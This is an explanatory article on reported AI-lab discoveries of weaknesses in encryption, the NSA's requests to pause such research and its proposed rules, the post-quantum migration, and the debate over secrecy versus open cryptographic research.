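A new encryption method does not protect messages already sent. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have the means, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting it. Suppose an embassy needs four years to change its encryption and wants each message to stay secret for ten years. If an attack on the old method becomes practical in eight years, an adversary who recorded the traffic can read today's messages two years too early, and the last messages sent before the change six years too early.

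Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote an update, carry less of this risk because a forgery only works while somebody still accepts the old kind of signature. Signatures are also harder to replace. More than 65 per cent of human traffic on Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption, according to quantum.security, while much of the work on signatures and certificates is unfinished.

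### From the research pauses to the December statements

The AI companies paused some of their research before the public heard of any discovery. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November, and The New York Times reported the NSA's role three days later.

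On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This does not rule out an attack that only a rich state could afford to use on a few targets, which would not be widespread, or one that needed two more years of work, which would not be immediate.

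The NSA separately told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's effort the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

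The standards agency NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, saying it had assessed the research that Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk systems, and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only Anthropic's published research, and that NIST did not say which of the older methods were affected.

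Anthropic and OpenAI partly filled that gap on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption while testing unreleased models, and the companies had promptly told the government. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the weakened methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give exact dates.

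Reuters reported the NSA's proposed rules the next day. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Axios reported on the same Sunday that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. That is a stronger claim than the companies had made in public, and "plausibly" leaves it unclear whether they had broken encryption or only thought they could.

### The published research and the secret findings

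Anthropic published separate research on 30 November about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem very hard to solve, and two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on that difficulty. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems but made the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers reviewed the work and judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

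Some early coverage presented the NSA's warning as a response to the lattice papers. The companies have since said that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the papers.

The public result therefore lowers confidence in the new methods, while the government is urging people to abandon old ones for reasons it will not fully explain. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the new methods are relatively young. Days earlier, in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, he had ranked lattice methods as the easiest target of three, followed by elliptic curves and then RSA. Using an old and a new method together is one way to limit the risk, because an attacker has to break both.

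No agency has publicly said which methods the secret findings weaken, and the claims in circulation are unconfirmed. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of those curves, was broken.

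Together, these claims look like stronger evidence than they are. Prince was offering a safe assumption, and Schneier was repeating what someone had told him. Valsorda relied on a list of methods that the NSA wants removed, but none of them had been approved for national security systems, so the agency had another reason to list them. The guidance even suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Rob Joyce thinks people are reading too much into the warnings.

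A cryptographer might also call a method "broken" when a new attack is much faster than the best known one, even if it is still too slow to use. Suppose the best known attack takes 2^128 steps, and a machine can perform a billion billion steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. A new attack that needed only 2^110 steps would excite cryptographers because it would be more than 260,000 times faster, but the machine would still need about 40 million years. If the new attack needed 2^80 steps, the machine would finish in two weeks.

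### The proposed rules

The NSA has shared its proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the government plans to make them binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

One proposal would require US security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Governments normally require clearances for contractors who handle official secrets, and have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the research to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work.

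Another proposal is for AI companies to make their models refuse when commercial users ask them to search encryption methods for weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards against developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. But a designer testing a new method needs the same help from a model as an attacker, so a refusal could block both. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove or avoid such limits.

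The NSA is also considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant result in AI-backed code-breaking. Under such a rule, a company whose model found a way to weaken an encryption method used by both banks and foreign governments would have to tell the NSA before it told the banks, the standards agency or other researchers. The NSA could check the result and prepare its own systems. It is not publicly known what obligations the NSA would then have to everyone else, including whether it could delay disclosure and for how long.

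The idea resembles China's rule that companies report software flaws to the state, but it would cover a much narrower set of discoveries. However, the NSA would receive the findings directly, whereas Chinese companies report to an industry ministry. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given the American government early notice of their discoveries and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

### The case for secrecy while people migrate

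Anthropic normally waits 90 days before publishing software flaws, but that would be far too short for a weakness in a method that the government may still be replacing in 2035. Publication can't be undone, and it would give the attack to every criminal and foreign intelligence service while most systems were still exposed.

Most defenders also don't need the details. A bank can replace RSA and elliptic curves without knowing how an attack works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the government's role. He has called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials are right to decide "who sees what when". OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the government, but the argument does not depend on Altman's motives.

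Secrecy about which methods are affected does more harm. A hospital group that can afford to replace only half of its equipment next year needs to know which half is more at risk. Rumours have spread in the absence of details, and the December announcement caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. But naming the method could also help attackers by showing them where to point their own models.

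### Objections to controlling the research

Anthropic and OpenAI come close to a position that accepts secrecy about a particular attack but opposes limits on looking for others. They are withholding their methods, but they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also note that people come to trust an encryption method only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it.

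This objection is especially strong during a migration. Governments are asking much of the world to move to lattice-based methods, and a pause in the best-equipped American laboratories means fewer attempts to test whether those methods are sound. If they have a serious weakness, it would be far better to discover it before hospitals and banks install them. The November lattice papers are the kind of work that strict controls could prevent or delay. They appeared even though Anthropic had reportedly paused in October, so the pause may have had exceptions, or the work may already have been finished.

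The other main objection is foreign competition. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, and he expects foreign companies to carry out the research that Americans may not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But the estimates are for models in general, and a Chinese laboratory might be further behind, or ahead, in cryptography.

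Castro, of the think tank ITIF, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. He recalls the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, with keys to be held by government agencies. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist and later one of the researchers behind the lawful hacking proposal, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. The comparison is imperfect because Clipper was a scheme for access, not a limit on research, but it shows an outsider finding a mistake in a system the government had vouched for.

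Geller (2026) writes in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that companies and independent experts have also told reporters that controls would harm national security. The companies' opposition is unsurprising because the rules would burden them. The academic cryptographers' complaint is harder to dismiss, because a clearance system could shut many of them out of their field.

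How much secrecy helps depends on how soon somebody else could find the same weaknesses. Secrecy protects most of the migration if a foreign laboratory needs five years, but if it needs only three months, secrecy gives defenders little extra time and leaves them less informed than the attackers. The companies have not said whether their two teams found the same weakness. If they did, that would suggest a third team could find it soon.

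### Did the NSA already know?

Soghoian asks whether the NSA discovered the weaknesses long before any AI company did and kept them secret so it could read other people's messages. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than any other American organisation. Yet the last American code-breaking successes the public knows about in detail date from the Second World War, and even the documents Edward Snowden leaked contained very little about code-breaking.

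He argues that if the NSA did know, an earlier warning could have prevented a rushed and expensive migration. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret. A first-look rule would make the need for outside participation more pressing, because the NSA could also decide what happened to other people's discoveries.

The public evidence does not settle the question. The NSA had not approved the methods for its most sensitive systems even before it wanted them removed, perhaps because it knew of a weakness or perhaps because it preferred a larger safety margin. It may have asked the companies to pause to protect the public during the migration, or to preserve its own access. Its call for rapid migration counts somewhat against the suspicion, since everyone who follows the advice becomes harder to spy on. But the agency may have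 expected to lose its advantage anyway once the companies had found the weaknesses.

A related suspicion concerns the unexplained "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied for elliptic curves in a US standard adopted in 2000. A standard procedure scrambles each seed to produce a curve, so nobody can easily choose a seed to get a particular curve. But if the NSA had secretly known that one curve in a million was weak, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds.

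If the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, the NSA is much less likely to have picked them to plant a backdoor, as many people suspect it did with Dual EC. The agency could still have known of a general attack on elliptic curves, because such an attack would work no matter how the seeds were produced.
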